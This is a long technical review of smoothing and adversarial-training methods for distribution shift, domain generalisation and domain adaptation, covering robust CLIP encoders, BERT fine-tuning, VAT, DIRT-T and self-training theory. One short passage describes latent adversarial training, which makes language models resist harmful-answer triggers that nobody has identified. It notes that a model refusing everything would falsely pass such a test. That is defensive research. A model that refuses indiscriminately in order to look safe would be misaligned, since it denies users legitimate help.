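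Robustness to attacks generalised poorly to shifted images. A model's accuracy under attack on ordinary test images predicted its accuracy under attack on shifted images almost perfectly linearly. Taori and colleagues found a similar relationship for accuracy without attacks. Extrapolating from this line, Li and colleagues concluded that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness on shifted data, however well they do on the original distribution. One would expect this result from a penalty that acts only near the training data.

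When two quantities are linearly correlated across models, a third may be causing both. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) reports a similar pattern across 6,466 network architectures, where those with higher accuracy under attack also tended to have higher accuracy on every CIFAR-10-C corruption except contrast. A better architecture could raise both scores. Because all the networks were adversarially trained, the comparison shows which architectures do well after such training but not whether the training helped.

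### Robust image encoders

More recent work starts from large pre-trained models such as CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give an image and its caption similar representations. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its representation with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". It can therefore classify images into classes for which it never had labelled examples, which is called *zero-shot* classification, but small perturbations of an image can easily make it misclassify the image.

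Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, which *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced, smooths the representation directly. Let φ₀ be CLIP's original image encoder and φ the new one, which starts as a copy. Fine-tuning then minimises the average over images of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖².

The new encoder must give every slightly altered image the representation that the old encoder gave the unaltered one. If the loss at an image is at most η², then φ(x) and φ(x + δ) are both within η of φ₀(x), so they are at most 2η apart. The fixed target φ₀(x) also prevents the encoder from bringing representations closer together simply by scaling them all down. The method needs neither labels nor the text encoder, and a model that already uses CLIP's representations can use the new encoder without retraining. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) adversarially fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder, but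 does not establish what happens when an attacker alters image and text together.

In practice the loss does not reach zero, and robust models are still less accurate on clean images. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compares CLIP with ten defended versions, some fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and others with a defence that acts only at test time. CLIP classified 59.72% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, and the defended versions between 27.76% and 54.54%. On photographs of aircraft, CLIP got 20.07% right and the defended versions between 3.24% and 18.15%. Aircraft are a shifted dataset for the encoders fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, and fine-tuning lowered their accuracy on it. Some of that drop may come from fine-tuning on a narrow set of images rather than from smoothing.

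Methods that followed FARE have mostly traded clean accuracy against accuracy under attack. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) tests several of them on 16 datasets after fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet. FARE kept the highest clean accuracy, but the paper's own method, which aligns perturbed images with varied text descriptions instead of with the old representation, was 17.46% more accurate under attack on average. Accuracy under attack is a poor guide to accuracy on new photographs (the correlation was −0.05 in Taori and colleagues' tests), so this gain does not show that an encoder would be more accurate on foggy images or on ImageNetV2.

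The fine-tuning data seems to matter as much as the loss. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on perturbed web images with their captions, using the same kind of loss as CLIP's original training. After fine-tuning on 100,000 image-caption pairs, one version of CLIP averaged 56.07% accuracy on clean images from 14 datasets and 35.13% under attack with a radius of 1/255. Using the same loss on ImageNet instead of web images improved neither clean accuracy nor robustness over earlier methods.

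## Does smoothing help on unseen domains and on new kinds of text?

Domain generalisation deals with shifts in which the new inputs are not altered versions of the training examples, and it uses no data from the new domain. For example, a model trained on photographs may be given a sketch of a dog, or a model trained on critics' one-line verdicts may be given a film fan's long review. Corrupted photographs are a different kind of shift because each is still a version of the original.

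Most of the experiments use two image benchmarks, PACS and Office-Home. PACS has seven object classes, each in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home has 65 classes, each in art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. Researchers usually hold out each domain in turn, train on the other three and average the four test accuracies.

Smoothing methods have at least one extra setting, such as a penalty weight or a perturbation radius, and results depend heavily on how researchers choose it. In *source validation*, they choose the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the source domains. In *test-domain validation*, they choose the setting with the highest accuracy on the new domain, which requires data from that domain.

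### A Jacobian penalty between the domains

Shui and colleagues tested their Jacobian penalty at random mixtures of one image from each source domain. They used a pre-trained ResNet-18 for φ and three fully connected layers for the head. They chose the settings by validation on the source domains.

They added the penalty to standard training and to three methods for learning a representation that works the same way in every source domain. *Alignment* trains φ until a second network cannot predict which domain a representation came from. *Conditional alignment* does the same within each class. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) penalises φ if different domains would need different heads. The table gives average accuracy in percent, without and with the penalty.

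| Base method | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.7 → 79.7 | 54.7 → 55.9 |
| Alignment | 79.2 → 81.6 | 56.1 → 58.3 |
| Conditional alignment | 80.3 → 83.3 | 56.3 → 59.1 |
| IRM | 72.6 → 76.0 | 54.6 → 56.9 |

The penalty helped in all eight cases, and the gains are larger than the spread between runs. Each result is a mean over five runs, with a standard deviation of about 1 point in each test domain. If the runs were independent, the 2.0-point gain from adding the penalty to standard training on PACS has a standard error of about 0.35 points. The columns for sketches and photographs appear to be swapped, which makes the results for single domains harder to use but does not affect the averages. Standard training is listed as getting 93.4% of sketches right and only 71.4% of photographs, the opposite of what other researchers find.

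A bigger concern is that Shui and colleagues' baseline may have been poorly tuned. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, also used a pre-trained ResNet-18, and their standard training reached 81.7% on PACS and 62.1% on Office-Home. Both figures are higher than Shui and colleagues' results for standard training with the penalty, and the Office-Home figure is also higher than their best combination. The comparison is loose, because Shui and colleagues averaged accuracy over classes and used a larger head. But their experiments don't rule out that the penalty looks useful because it makes up for a poorly tuned baseline.

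The penalty raised accuracy more for conditional alignment than for standard training (3.0 points versus 2.0 on PACS, and 2.8 versus 1.2 on Office-Home). This fits the idea that alignment leads to over-matching and that smoothness limits it. However, IRM also gained more than standard training, perhaps because it started from the lowest accuracy on both benchmarks and had more room to improve.

Too strong a penalty reduces accuracy. When Shui and colleagues increased the penalty's weight in conditional alignment on PACS, accuracy first rose and then fell. A very large weight pushes the representation φ towards a constant.

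Shui and colleagues also tracked the Jacobian norm during training on Office-Home. The norm fell slowly without the penalty and faster with it. Since the head can undo any shrinking of φ, the faster drop doesn't show that the network's predictions became smoother. They also didn't compare their method with the same penalty applied at ordinary training images, so the experiments don't show whether applying it between the domains matters.

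### When colour predicts the label

ColorMNIST tests models on a spurious correlation that reverses. Shui and colleagues took 5,000 handwritten digits and gave label 0 to the digits 0 to 4 and label 1 to the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matches the label in 90% of cases in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in a third.

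In one test, models were trained on the first two domains and tested on the third. Colour predicted the label 85% of the time in training, better than shape did, but the same rule was right only 10% of the time in the new domain. Guessing would give 50% accuracy there. The penalty raised accuracy from 26.8% to 29.1% for standard training, from 26.7% to 27.9% for alignment, from 27.1% to 30.6% for conditional alignment, and from 40.7% to 51.2% for IRM. Only IRM with the penalty reached the level of guessing, and the other methods still relied mostly on colour.

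The penalty raised average accuracy over all three test domains from 50.9% to 54.5% for standard training and from 52.2% to 57.7% for conditional alignment. Most of this gain comes from the two domains where colour was not misleading. When the test domain is the one where colour matches the label 90% of the time, the match rates in the two source domains are 80% and 10%, or 45% overall. Colour is then nearly useless for predicting the label across the source domains, so the network has to learn shape. On this test domain, the penalty raised the accuracy of standard training from 60.2% to 65.0%, still well below the 75% achievable from shape alone.

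This gain may be an ordinary reduction in overfitting. In another experiment, Shui and colleagues trained networks on the domains with 80% and 10% matches and reported over 95% accuracy on them, with and without the penalty. But because of the random flips, no rule can exceed 85% on new images from those two domains, even if it knows which domain each image belongs to. The networks must therefore have memorised individual labels, including flipped ones. A smoother φ makes this harder because it cannot separate two similar digits as sharply. Less memorisation would help on new digits of any colour, so this benefit has little to do with the change of domain.

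### One perturbation per image, or one per domain

Ordinary adversarial training, which finds a separate perturbation for each image, barely changes average accuracy on unseen domains. Wang and colleagues compared it with standard training on PACS, Office-Home, VLCS (photographs from four collections) and NICO (objects in varied contexts, such as cats on grass). With the same fixed settings for every dataset, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 71.1% to 71.2%. With settings chosen by a small search, it lowered the average from 72.9% to 72.7%, with a gain of 1.8 points on VLCS and a loss of 3.5 on NICO.

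Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found similar results. Per-image adversarial training gained 0.5 points on PACS, made no difference on the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, and lost 1.6 points on NICO. Two older adversarial methods they tested, which aim at robustness to Wasserstein shifts, did worse than standard training on every dataset in that comparison.

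One reason is that the change from a photograph to a cartoon is far larger than any perturbation radius in normal use. When Wang and colleagues increased the radius on NICO, accuracy fell sharply. A perturbation fitted to one image can alter anything in it, including a cat's outline, so a large one damages the core features along with the spurious ones.

What changes between domains, on the other hand, is often something that many images in a domain share, such as a drawing style or a grassy background. Both papers therefore use one perturbation for all images in a domain. In Xin and colleagues' version, *domain-wise adversarial training*, each source domain e has its own perturbation δₑ, and each training step does the following for every domain:

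1. Draw a batch of images from the domain.
2. Take one gradient step on δₑ that raises the average loss over the batch.
3. If δₑ is now longer than the radius ε, shorten it to ε.
4. Add δₑ to every image in the batch and update the weights.

The perturbation carries over from one batch to the next, so it gradually adapts to the whole domain and not to a single batch.

For a small radius, Xin and colleagues show how the two kinds of training differ. Per-image training adds the penalty

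ε × average of ‖∇ₓℓ‖

to the standard loss, where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Domain-wise training adds, for each domain,

ε × ‖average of ∇ₓℓ‖.

Suppose a domain has two images with gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4). Both gradients have length 5, so the per-image penalty is 5ε. Their average is (3, 0), so the domain-wise penalty is 3ε. The second coordinate cancels out, so the network may stay as sensitive to it as before. At the same radius, the domain-wise penalty is never larger than the per-image one. If the domain-wise penalty works better, the reason must be that it smooths in more useful directions or allows a larger radius, not that it makes the network smoother overall.

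The argument that these directions correspond to the background is incomplete. For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, adding δ to every image adds the same number, w·δ, to every score. The worst δ of a given size points along w or directly against it, and its effect depends only on the length of w, not on whether the weights lie on the grass or on the cat. Any special effect on backgrounds must therefore come from the nonlinear parts of the network. Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about linear classifiers, but it gives only a lower bound on the reliance on a spurious feature, and a smaller lower bound doesn't imply less reliance.

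Xin and colleagues also relate their method to IRM. The IRM penalty likewise averages a gradient over a domain before measuring its size, but it takes the gradient with respect to a factor that multiplies the network's output. Apart from a constant factor and the bias terms, the two formulas agree if every domain consists of a single image and the perturbation is a multiple of that image. This similarity doesn't imply that the methods learn similar representations from real domains.

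### Adding structure to the shared perturbation

Wang and colleagues propose two refinements, MAT and LDAT. MAT keeps k perturbations for each domain, with k usually between 5 and 20, and adds a weighted average of them to every image. LDAT writes the perturbation for each colour channel as a product of two thin matrices, which limits its rank to l. At rank 1, every row of the pattern is a multiple of the same row, as in stripes or a gradual change in lighting. Higher ranks allow more detail. Wang and colleagues reason that backgrounds and styles contain many repeated elements, so a low-rank pattern can imitate them.

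Unlike LDAT, MAT as defined doesn't restrict the perturbation beyond limiting its length to ε. A weighted average of perturbations of length at most ε also has length at most ε, and every perturbation within that limit can be written as such an average. MAT therefore allows exactly the same perturbations as a single shared δₑ, and k can only affect how the search finds one. Yet on ColorMNIST, MAT's accuracy fell from 65.4% with a small k to 34.9% with k = 200 and 23.4% with k = 1,000, so the method seems sensitive to the details of the search.

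The next table shows Wang and colleagues' main results in percent, with standard errors over three runs.

| Dataset | Standard | Per-image | MAT | LDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.7 ± 0.3 | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 82.3 ± 0.5 | 82.6 ± 0.5 |
| Office-Home | 62.1 ± 0.1 | 62.1 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 2.1 | 61.0 ± 0.9 |
| VLCS | 74.4 ± 1.0 | 76.2 ± 0.3 | 74.6 ± 0.8 | 75.3 ± 0.3 |
| NICO | 73.2 ± 1.9 | 69.7 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 | 74.4 ± 1.6 |
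| ColorMNIST, colour rule reversed | 28.1 ± 1.5 | 29.1 ± 1.5 | 65.4 ± 8.1 | 52.5 ± 5.4 |

Without ColorMNIST, MAT's average gain over standard training is about 1.0 point (standard error about 0.9) and LDAT's is about 0.5 (standard error 0.7), so neither is clearly different from zero. MAT and LDAT also had a slight advantage in tuning, because Wang and colleagues used test accuracy on PACS to narrow the range of some of the methods' settings. On NICO, they chose settings using a separate validation domain, so those results depend on labelled data from one domain beyond those used for training.

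### Do the gains survive a fair search?

ColorMNIST is the only dataset with a dramatic improvement, and for it Wang and colleagues used test-domain validation. They state that the differences between methods are marginal with source validation. Xin and colleagues give the numbers for both choices, comparing standard and domain-wise adversarial training:

| Validation data | Test domains | Standard | Domain-wise |
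|---|---|---|---|
| Source domains | Average of three | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Source domains | Colour rule reversed | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Test domain | Average of three | 58.5 | 68.4 |
| Test domain | Colour rule reversed | 30.0 | 47.5 |

A gain of almost 10 points disappears with source validation, because a network that uses colour is right 85% of the time on the source domains, while one that uses only shape is right 75% of the time. Source validation therefore rejects the networks that would do well after the reversal. Domain-wise training, with radii of up to 100 in the search, can apparently produce such networks, but identifying them requires labelled data from the new domain. Even the selected networks got 47.5% right in the reversed domain, slightly worse than guessing.

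The other datasets give little reason to prefer the method. In Xin and colleagues' main comparison, domain-wise training gained 0.5 points on both PACS and NICO and 0.1 on Terra Incognita. The NICO result had an uncertainty of 1.7 points, and accuracy on NICO dropped to between 64.6% and 67.9% for radii from 1 to 10. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset, by contrast, a shared perturbation remained harmless at large radii.

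Xin and colleagues also tested dependence on backgrounds directly. They trained on images in which each object had been pasted onto a background from another image of its own class, and tested on images with backgrounds from random classes. Accuracy was 71.9% with standard training and 72.6% with domain-wise training. They don't report a spread for either figure. If the method removed most of the dependence on backgrounds, one would expect a larger difference.

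The broadest comparison uses DomainBed, a public testbed that runs all methods under the same protocol with a random search over settings. In its original tests, no specialised method clearly beat carefully tuned standard training. On six of its datasets, standard training averages 70.9% and domain-wise adversarial training 71.2%. If the reported uncertainties are standard errors, that difference is about one standard error. Input mixup, a smoothing method that needs much less compute, averages 71.3%. CORAL, which matches simple statistics of the representation across domains and has no smoothing penalty, does best at 71.8%.

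That comparison doesn't include Shui and colleagues' Jacobian penalty. Its gains are larger and more consistent, and they were obtained using source validation, so it is the most promising of these methods for new image domains. But its benefit is uncertain until someone tests it in a standard training run that reaches 82% on PACS.

### New kinds of text

For text, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, with worst-case perturbations of the word embeddings. They used three tasks, each with several sources of text:

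- *Sentiment*: decide whether a film review is positive. SST-2 has short excerpts from professional critics, and IMDb has full-length reviews by the public.
- *Entailment* (the MNLI dataset): decide whether one sentence follows from another. The training text comes from telephone conversations, and the new text from letters and face-to-face conversations.
- *Similarity* (the STS-B dataset): rate how similar two sentences are. Two of the sources are news and two are captions.

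In the table, sentiment and entailment scores are accuracies in percent, and similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. All scores are for text from the new source.

| Training text → new text | Standard | Adversarial, ℓ2 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 90.06 | 91.50 | 91.32 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 87.00 | 88.53 | 88.07 |
| Telephone → letters | 82.45 | 83.76 | 84.07 |
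| Telephone → face-to-face | 81.56 | 83.59 | 83.59 |
| Captions: Images → MSRvid | 89.52 | 90.61 | 90.09 |
| Captions: MSRvid → Images | 84.12 | 83.63 | 83.11 |
| News: Headlines → MSRpar | 62.07 | 64.48 | 67.67 |
| News: MSRpar → Headlines | 75.58 | 75.27 | 76.12 |

Adversarial training improved six of the eight results with the ℓ2 norm and seven with ℓ∞. The entailment results are the clearest sign of a benefit specific to new text. Accuracy on telephone conversations hardly changed, at 83.01% with standard training and 83.16% or 82.90% with adversarial training, while accuracy on letters and face-to-face conversations rose by 1.3 to 2.0 points. These distribution shifts are mild, however, since accuracy with standard training was only 0.6 points lower on letters and 1.5 points lower on face-to-face conversations than on telephone conversations.

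The similarity results are more mixed. Both norms lowered the score on new text from MSRvid to Images, and the ℓ2 norm also lowered it from MSRpar to Headlines. Yi and colleagues also report the gap between scores on familiar and new text, and count smaller gaps as support for their theory. From MSRvid to Images, the ℓ∞ norm narrowed the gap from 14.43 to 13.54, but only because the score fell more on familiar text (by 1.90) than on new text (by 1.01), so standard training is still better for rating the new captions.

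The largest gain was 5.6 points, on the shift from Headlines to MSRpar. The score on familiar text fell from 97.59 to 95.75, but the gain clearly outweighed the loss. A user would have had no obvious way to predict which pair would gain and which would lose, since both involve a change of source within the same genre.

Yi and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, and most of the gains are between 1 and 2 points. Chance is a less likely explanation because so many of the gains are in the same direction, but the pairs within a task are related, so the eight pairs are not independent tests. The comparison also doesn't include random perturbations of the embeddings, so the text results can't show that searching for the worst direction is necessary. On images, random noise did about as well as adversarial training once the noise was applied to only half of the examples.

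### Larger language models

Pre-training may already provide some of the smoothness that adversarial fine-tuning adds. Yi and colleagues compared BERT, a randomly initialised copy of it, and RoBERTa, which has the same structure but was pre-trained for longer on more text. They perturbed the word embeddings with three steps of adversarial search and measured how far the last layer's hidden states moved. They also measured the angle between the original and perturbed states, which doesn't depend on their scale. BERT's hidden states changed less than the random network's, and RoBERTa's changed least.

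Earlier work had found that RoBERTa also handles new kinds of text better than BERT. Yi and colleagues suggest that its greater smoothness may be the reason. But RoBERTa was pre-trained on more text, which probably covered more of the new kinds, and that alone could explain its accuracy. A comparison of three networks can't separate the two explanations. If Yi and colleagues are right, adversarial fine-tuning should bring smaller gains for models with more pre-training. Current language models have had far more pre-training than BERT, and most of them generate text instead of choosing a label, so gains of 1 or 2 points on BERT are a poor guide to the gains they would see.

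Perturbing hidden states in such models may also help developers prevent a kind of harmful answer without knowing which prompts would trigger it. The method, often called *latent adversarial training*, searches for a limited change to the hidden states at some layer that makes the harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to answer acceptably despite this change. In principle, this covers triggers that nobody has thought of, as long as they affect the hidden states in a similar way.

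The search covers a small region around the hidden states that training prompts produce. As with a change of image domain, an unfamiliar prompt may produce states far outside that region. Some perturbed states may also correspond to no possible prompt, as with word embeddings. A fair test therefore needs harmful triggers that were not used in training or to choose the radius. It also needs ordinary questions, because a model that refuses to answer anything would pass a test made up only of harmful triggers.

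## What changes when unlabelled data from the new distribution are available?

*Domain adaptation* trains on labelled *source* data and unlabelled inputs from the new domain, called the *target*, whereas domain generalisation trains without target inputs. A hospital with a new scanner, for instance, soon has plenty of new scans but few confirmed diagnoses. With these unlabelled inputs, a smoothing penalty can act around the target data as well as the source data.

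### The cluster assumption

Unlabelled inputs show which regions are dense but not which label belongs there, so using them requires an assumption that connects density to labels. The *cluster assumption* is that inputs form dense groups and that all inputs in a group share a class. If it holds, a good decision boundary runs through the sparse region between groups.

VAT can move the boundary to a region with few target inputs, as it did in Miyato and colleagues' toy problem. If the boundary cuts through a dense group of target inputs, many of them have a high penalty, so reducing the average penalty pushes the boundary out of the group.

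But a network can also reach a VAT penalty of zero by giving every target input the same uncertain prediction, such as 50% for each of two classes. *Entropy minimisation* prevents this. The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p(y) log p(y), is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction and 0.056 for 99–1, so minimising it makes the network assign a high probability to one class.

Entropy minimisation alone can also leave the boundary inside a dense group of target inputs, and adding VAT prevents this. Suppose the inputs lie 0.01 apart on a line, and the boundary runs midway between two of them in the middle of the group. If the network's score changes by 1,000 per unit, the two nearest inputs have scores of 5 and −5, so their predictions are over 99% confident and their entropy is about 0.04. Entropy is therefore low at every training input. But a VAT perturbation of length 0.1 moves the nearby inputs across the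 boundary, which makes the VAT penalty very large. With both penalties, predictions on the target inputs must be confident and stable, so the boundary has to move out of the group.

Entropy minimisation can help even without a smoothness penalty. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares three methods that adapt a network to corrupted CIFAR-10 images during testing. TENT, which minimises entropy, had the largest average gain, especially on the noisiest images, but it made predictions worse on some batches.

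### VADA and DIRT-T

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combined both penalties with alignment of the source and target representations. If φ is flexible and the two domains don't overlap, alignment alone is a weak constraint because φ can over-match, as in Shui and colleagues' example.

Their first method, VADA (virtual adversarial domain adaptation), repeats three steps:

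1. Draw a batch of labelled source inputs and a batch of unlabelled target inputs.
2. Update the discriminator, the second network that alignment uses, to tell the two sets of representations apart.
3. Update the network to reduce

source loss + λ_d × alignment loss + λ_s × VAT on source inputs + λ_t × (VAT + entropy on target inputs).

The source loss can hold the network back, because the best classifier for the source may not be the best one for the target. The second method, DIRT-T (decision-boundary iterative refinement training with a teacher), therefore starts from the VADA network and drops the source data and the alignment loss:

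1. Freeze a copy of the current network as the teacher.
2. Update the network to reduce λ_t × (VAT + entropy on target inputs) + β × KL(teacher's prediction ‖ network's prediction).
3. After a fixed number of updates, make the current network the new teacher and repeat.

The KL term keeps each round of changes small. Without it, accuracy fell immediately when the target was CIFAR-10. When the target was handwritten digits, accuracy rose at first but sometimes dropped sharply later.

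### What each part contributes

Shu and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The table gives percent accuracy on the target domain. MNIST contains handwritten digits, MNIST-M contains the same digits on coloured backgrounds, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs. STL-10 contains photographs and shares nine classes with CIFAR-10.

| Source → target | Source only | Alignment | + entropy | + VAT (VADA) | Then DIRT-T |
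|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 59.9 | 94.6 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 82.4 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 94.5 | 99.4 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 40.9 | 60.6 | 66.8 | 73.3 | 76.5 |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 88.6 | 90.1 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 86.2 | 97.5 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.3 | – |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 68.6 | 71.4 | 73.3 |

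On average, alignment adds 7.8 points, entropy minimisation another 4.5, and VAT another 3.4. VAT helps in six of the seven tasks, but most of its average gain comes from the two transfers between MNIST and SVHN. Over the other five tasks, it adds an average of 1.2 points. It hurts only on STL-10, whose training set is very small. Shu and colleagues did not use DIRT-T on STL-10 because so few inputs give a poor estimate of the entropy.

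The ablation has no row for VAT without entropy minimisation, so we can't tell from it what VAT achieves alone. But VAT still matters after refinement. Removing it from both stages lowers the final accuracy from 99.4% to 96.3% when adapting from SVHN to MNIST, and from 76.5% to 68.6% in the other direction.

These gains are mostly larger than those of smoothing methods that have no target data, but Shu and colleagues tuned the loss weights for each task on 1,000 labelled target examples, which someone with only unlabelled data would not have. The results above also use *instance normalisation*, a preprocessing step that removes differences in brightness and contrast between images and can affect accuracy more than smoothing does. It raised VADA's accuracy from 47.5% to 73.3% from MNIST to SVHN, four times the gain from VAT, but lowered it from 97.9% to 94.5% from SVHN to MNIST.

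Another experiment supports the idea that alignment needs an additional constraint. On MNIST → SVHN, Shu and colleagues applied alignment at different depths. When they aligned features four layers before the output, a simple classifier could barely tell the domains apart and source accuracy was 97.0%, but target accuracy was only 40.0%. With VADA's extra penalties, target accuracy was 61.5%, while source accuracy was almost the same and the domains were about as hard to tell apart. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of VAT from that of entropy minimisation.

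### Why consistency can correct wrong labels

A network trained on the source can make predictions for the target inputs. *Self-training* uses these predictions as labels, called *pseudo-labels*, to train a new network. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that the new network can correct most of the old one's mistakes if it must also give the same prediction to an input and its slightly perturbed versions.

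Their result concerns the target distribution and assumes that:

- every input has exactly one true class;
- at most a small fraction μ of inputs can reach a different true class within the allowed perturbation (*separation*);
- in every class, less than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong;
- any part of a class no larger than the greatest fraction of wrong pseudo-labels in any class has a neighbourhood more than three times as large, or one that covers the whole class (*expansion*).

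Two inputs are neighbours if their sets of allowed perturbations overlap. With perturbations of length at most r and no data augmentation, that means they are at most 2r apart. Expansion therefore rules out small groups within a class that have no neighbours in the rest of the class.

A class of 1,000 images, 100 of them with wrong pseudo-labels, illustrates the proof. Suppose that neighbourhoods are at least six times as large as the sets they surround, and that a perfectly consistent classifier repeats 50 of the 100 mistakes. The neighbourhood of those 50 images contains at least 300 images of the class. At most 100 of these have wrong pseudo-labels, so at least 200 have correct ones. Because the classifier is consistent, it must give these 200 images the wrong label too.

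The classifier then disagrees with at least 250 pseudo-labels: at least 200 correct ones and the 50 wrong ones it corrected. A classifier that labels every image correctly fits the pseudo-labels better, because it disagrees with only the 100 wrong ones. By the same count, a consistent best-fitting classifier repeats at most 20 of the mistakes. It may also make up to 20 new ones, so the error falls from 10% to at most 4%.

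The general theorem also allows for imperfect separation. For the classifier that minimises a weighted sum of disagreement with the pseudo-labels and inconsistency,

target error ≤ [2/(c − 1)] × pseudo-label error + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ.

Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and one divided by the largest pseudo-label error in any class. With c = 6, a pseudo-label error of 10% in every class and μ = 0.5%, the limit is 4% + 1.2% = 5.2%. With c = 4, the limit rises to 8%, and as c approaches 3 the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

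Unlike the earlier bounds, this one has no term for the distance between source and target. A large shift does not weaken the theorem's guarantee as long as the source network still labels more than two thirds of every target class correctly.

Expansion can hold even if a class is widely spread. Wei and colleagues give an example in which each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with points at a distance of about 1 from the centre. A perturbation radius of 3/(2√d) is enough to give sets of up to 16% of the class an expansion factor of 6. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, that radius is about 0.027, while two typical points of the same class are about 1.4 apart.

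Expansion is much harder to verify for real images, because training images are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues instead searched the images a generative model can produce. For misclassified images, they found correctly classified neighbours much closer than any in a training set of 100,000 generated images. This makes expansion plausible but doesn't establish that every small part of a real class expands enough.

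The theorem also describes idealised training. VAT only approximates the worst perturbation, and VADA minimises entropy instead of fitting fixed pseudo-labels. Wei and colleagues note that entropy minimisation is closely related to pseudo-labelling in which the labels change at every update.

### When a whole cluster starts on the wrong side

Smoothing moves a boundary out of a cluster, but the unlabelled data do not determine the direction. Suppose each input is a single number. In the source domain, class 0 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and class 1 between 5 and 6, and the network puts its boundary halfway between them, at 3. In the target domain, a sensor adds a positive constant to every reading, so both clusters move to the right.

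If the boundary cuts through a target cluster, the VAT and entropy penalties fall as it moves towards the nearer edge of the cluster. The results for three shifts are:

| Shift | Class 0 in the target | Class 0 misclassified before smoothing | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.2 to 3.2 | 20% | 0% |
| 2.8 | 2.8 to 3.8 | 80% | 100% |
| 3.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 100% | 100% |

With a shift of 2.2, smoothing moves the boundary out of the cluster to the right, which corrects every mistake. With 2.8, it moves the boundary out to the left, and the few predictions that were correct become wrong too. If the two classes are equally common, overall target accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. With 3.5, the entire cluster starts on the wrong side of the boundary. The few inputs near the boundary push it further left, and the network becomes more confident in its wrong predictions.

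In this example, with a shift of 3.5, a boundary at 4.75 would classify both domains perfectly, but it lies in a gap 0.5 wide between class 0 in the target and class 1 in the source. The wrong boundary lies in a gap 2.5 wide. A preference for boundaries far from the data therefore favours the wrong boundary, even under a pure covariate shift, where the labelling rule never changes.

This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' theorem, because only the first shift leaves less than a third of class 0 with wrong pseudo-labels. Theory for linear models has a similar condition. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a result where self-training converges to the true classifier if its starting point meets certain assumptions.

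Alignment can prevent the outcome in the table. If the classes are equally common in both domains, half of the source representations lie on class 0's side of the head's boundary, so φ cannot match them if it sends every target input to the other side. But φ could still match the domains by swapping the two clusters, which would make every target prediction wrong. Wei and colleagues' separate theorem for training without any labels or pseudo-labels does not rule out this swap, because a consistent classifier can recover the groups without identifying which class each one belongs to.

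### Recent uses

In recent methods, VAT is often one of several loss terms. Ott and Mutschler's CPDA, published in August 2026, classifies time series such as motion-sensor readings. It aligns the representations of each class separately, using true labels for the source and the network's predicted probabilities for the target. If the network assigns a whole target cluster to the wrong class, this alignment pulls the cluster towards the wrong source class.

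CPDA includes two safeguards against bad pseudo-labels. The first, VAT, acts on both source and target inputs from the start of training. The second is a term that favours predictions that are confident and spread across classes. Its weight rises gradually because early pseudo-labels may be unreliable. The spread requirement penalises a network that assigns every target input to one class, but not one that swaps two equally common classes.

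Ott and Mutschler compared CPDA with 30 other methods, using the same convolutional network throughout. The table below gives accuracy and *macro-F1* in percent. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The first three datasets contain recordings of people's movements from phones or similar devices, and the last contains recordings of brain activity during sleep. Each domain is a different person.

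| Dataset | Alignment alone | DIRT-T | CPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHAR | 76.9 / 75.9 | 80.1 / 79.5 | 81.8 / 80.3 |
| UCI HAR | 87.0 / 86.3 | 92.0 / 92.0 | 91.9 / 91.9 |
| WISDM | 63.4 / 45.2 | 61.3 / 34.5 | 63.9 / 44.5 |
| Sleep EEG | 73.1 / 62.0 | 73.5 / 61.2 | 74.4 / 64.2 |

It is unknown how much of CPDA's gain comes from VAT. In their search over settings, Ott and Mutschler varied the VAT weight from 0.01 to 0.25 but never set it to zero, although they did try zero for the term that rewards confident predictions. CPDA beats DIRT-T by 1.7 points on HHAR and 0.9 on sleep EEG, but DIRT-T also uses VAT, so these advantages must come from some other difference between the methods.

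DIRT-T beats alignment alone by 3 to 5 points on HHAR and UCI HAR, which supports the combination of VAT, entropy minimisation and refinement. On WISDM, it loses only 2 points of accuracy but almost 11 points of macro-F1, probably because it merges rare activities into common ones, as happens when a cluster ends up on the wrong side of a boundary. Confirming this would require a breakdown by class rather than averages.

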